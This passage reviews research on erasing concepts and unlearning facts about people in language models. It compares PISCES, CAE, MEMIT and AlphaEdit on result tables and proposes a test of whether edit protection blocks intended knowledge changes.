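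Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The similar domains for Harry Potter included *The Lord of the Rings*. The last two columns show accuracy on the erased concept after retraining on related text that did not contain the answers.

| Method | Concept, Gemma | Concept, Llama | Similar domains, Gemma | Similar domains, Llama | Concept after retraining, Gemma | Concept after retraining, Llama |
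|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 24.5 | 38.0 | 58.7 | 52.1 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 73.6 | 40.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 21.2 | 53.9 | 71.1 | 85.4 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 8.3 | 77.2 | 86.7 | 79.4 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 7.7 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 51.5 | 65.4 |

PISCES had the best score in every column, but not always by much. In Llama, RMU was almost as good at removing the concept and preserving similar domains, with differences well within the margins of error. PISCES's clearest advantage in Llama was resistance to retraining, although the model still recovered to about two thirds of its original accuracy.

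The method also depends on the autoencoder having a feature for the concept. It worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well for uranium. Erasing more features tended to lower general knowledge scores, probably because each conversion to features and back adds a small error.

PISCES doesn't protect a list of related facts, so nothing in its design prevents the wanted consequences of removing a concept. Suppressing Harry Potter's features should also affect questions that the model answers using its knowledge of him, unless it has memorised the answers separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested questions about the concept, similar domains, general knowledge and writing quality, but didn't separately test answers that depend on the concept indirectly.

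### Making edits about one person consistent

Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, tried to increase one kind of wanted spread. They wanted a model to forget everything about a person, including facts that no single edit would cover. Editing each fact separately can produce conflicting updates, so some wordings still bring out the old answer.

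Their method, CAE, collects facts about the person from Wikidata and turns them into prompts with several wordings. About 70 prompts per person were enough. For each prompt *j*, it finds a vector *δ_j* that, when added to the activation *h_j*, makes the model respond as if it didn't know the answer. It also adds a penalty that keeps each altered activation close to the average of the previous ones:

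$$\lambda\,\Big\|(h_j+\delta_j)-\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i<j}(h_i+\delta_i)\Big\|^2$$

It then writes these changes into the weights of several layers with an update like MEMIT's. The prompts therefore push the model towards similar activations and a shared "unknown" response.

Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 people from RWKU, an unlearning benchmark. The table gives percentage scores for Llama 3 8B. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last. The first column averages scores on several kinds of question about the person. Reversed questions presumably give the fact and ask for the person. Neighbouring facts are closely related to the person, but the model should keep them.

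| Method | All questions about the person | Reversed questions | Questions in other languages | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 88.0 | 45.6 | 90.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.3 | 42.8 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 47.5 | 36.1 | 76.4 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 29.6 | 23.0 | 72.2 |

CAE forgot the most, including on reversed questions and questions in other languages, where forgetting is wanted. But it also lost the most neighbouring facts of the three. According to the paper, CAE preserves neighbouring knowledge better than earlier approaches, which is true of some training and prompting methods but not of these two editing methods. It is also unclear whether the consistency penalty helps, because changing its weight *λ* from 0.01 to 0.2 made little difference and the comparison doesn't include *λ* = 0.

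A smaller test suggests that the damage can reach people with no obvious connection to the target. The model unlearned five people in turn. When it unlearned Bruce Lee, its score on questions about Jackie Chan, another martial arts star, fell from 0.79 to 0.57. When it then unlearned Jackie Chan, its score for someone the paper lists only as "Warren", who was not yet a target, fell from 0.76 to 0.26. The score for the fifth person barely changed. Han and colleagues instead emphasise that later edits did not bring back people the model had already forgotten.

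AlphaEdit's row may be the best available evidence that protection can block wanted changes. AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT mainly in the projection. It preserved more neighbouring facts than MEMIT but hardly changed the answers to reversed questions. PISCES's tests on Llama 3.1 8B show a similar pattern. But AlphaEdit also caused much less forgetting on direct questions about the person, so the edits may have been too weak overall, rather than the projection blocking only their consequences. AlphaEdit's success on CounterFact shows that the projection doesn't always weaken an edit this much.

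### Separating facts to change from facts to protect

CLaRE could supply a list of entangled facts to protect, but the list would include some that ought to change with the edit. AlphaEdit can make many edits at once, so a developer who edits a model to place Rome in France could also change the Colosseum's country to France and protect the fact that Milan is in Italy. This would work only if the keys for the Colosseum and Milan differ enough, and someone would first have to list the edit's consequences.

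A good test of whether protection blocks wanted changes would start with edits that do produce them, such as those on Iofinova and Alistarh's correlated data, where ROME usually changed the matching fact too. Researchers could repeat those edits with AlphaEdit's projection, once with the matching facts among the protected keys and once without. They would need to check that the direct edits were equally successful in both cases. Any remaining difference in how often the matching fact changed would show how much the protection had blocked. A ripple curve like RippleBench's could not show this because it measures only lost accuracy.
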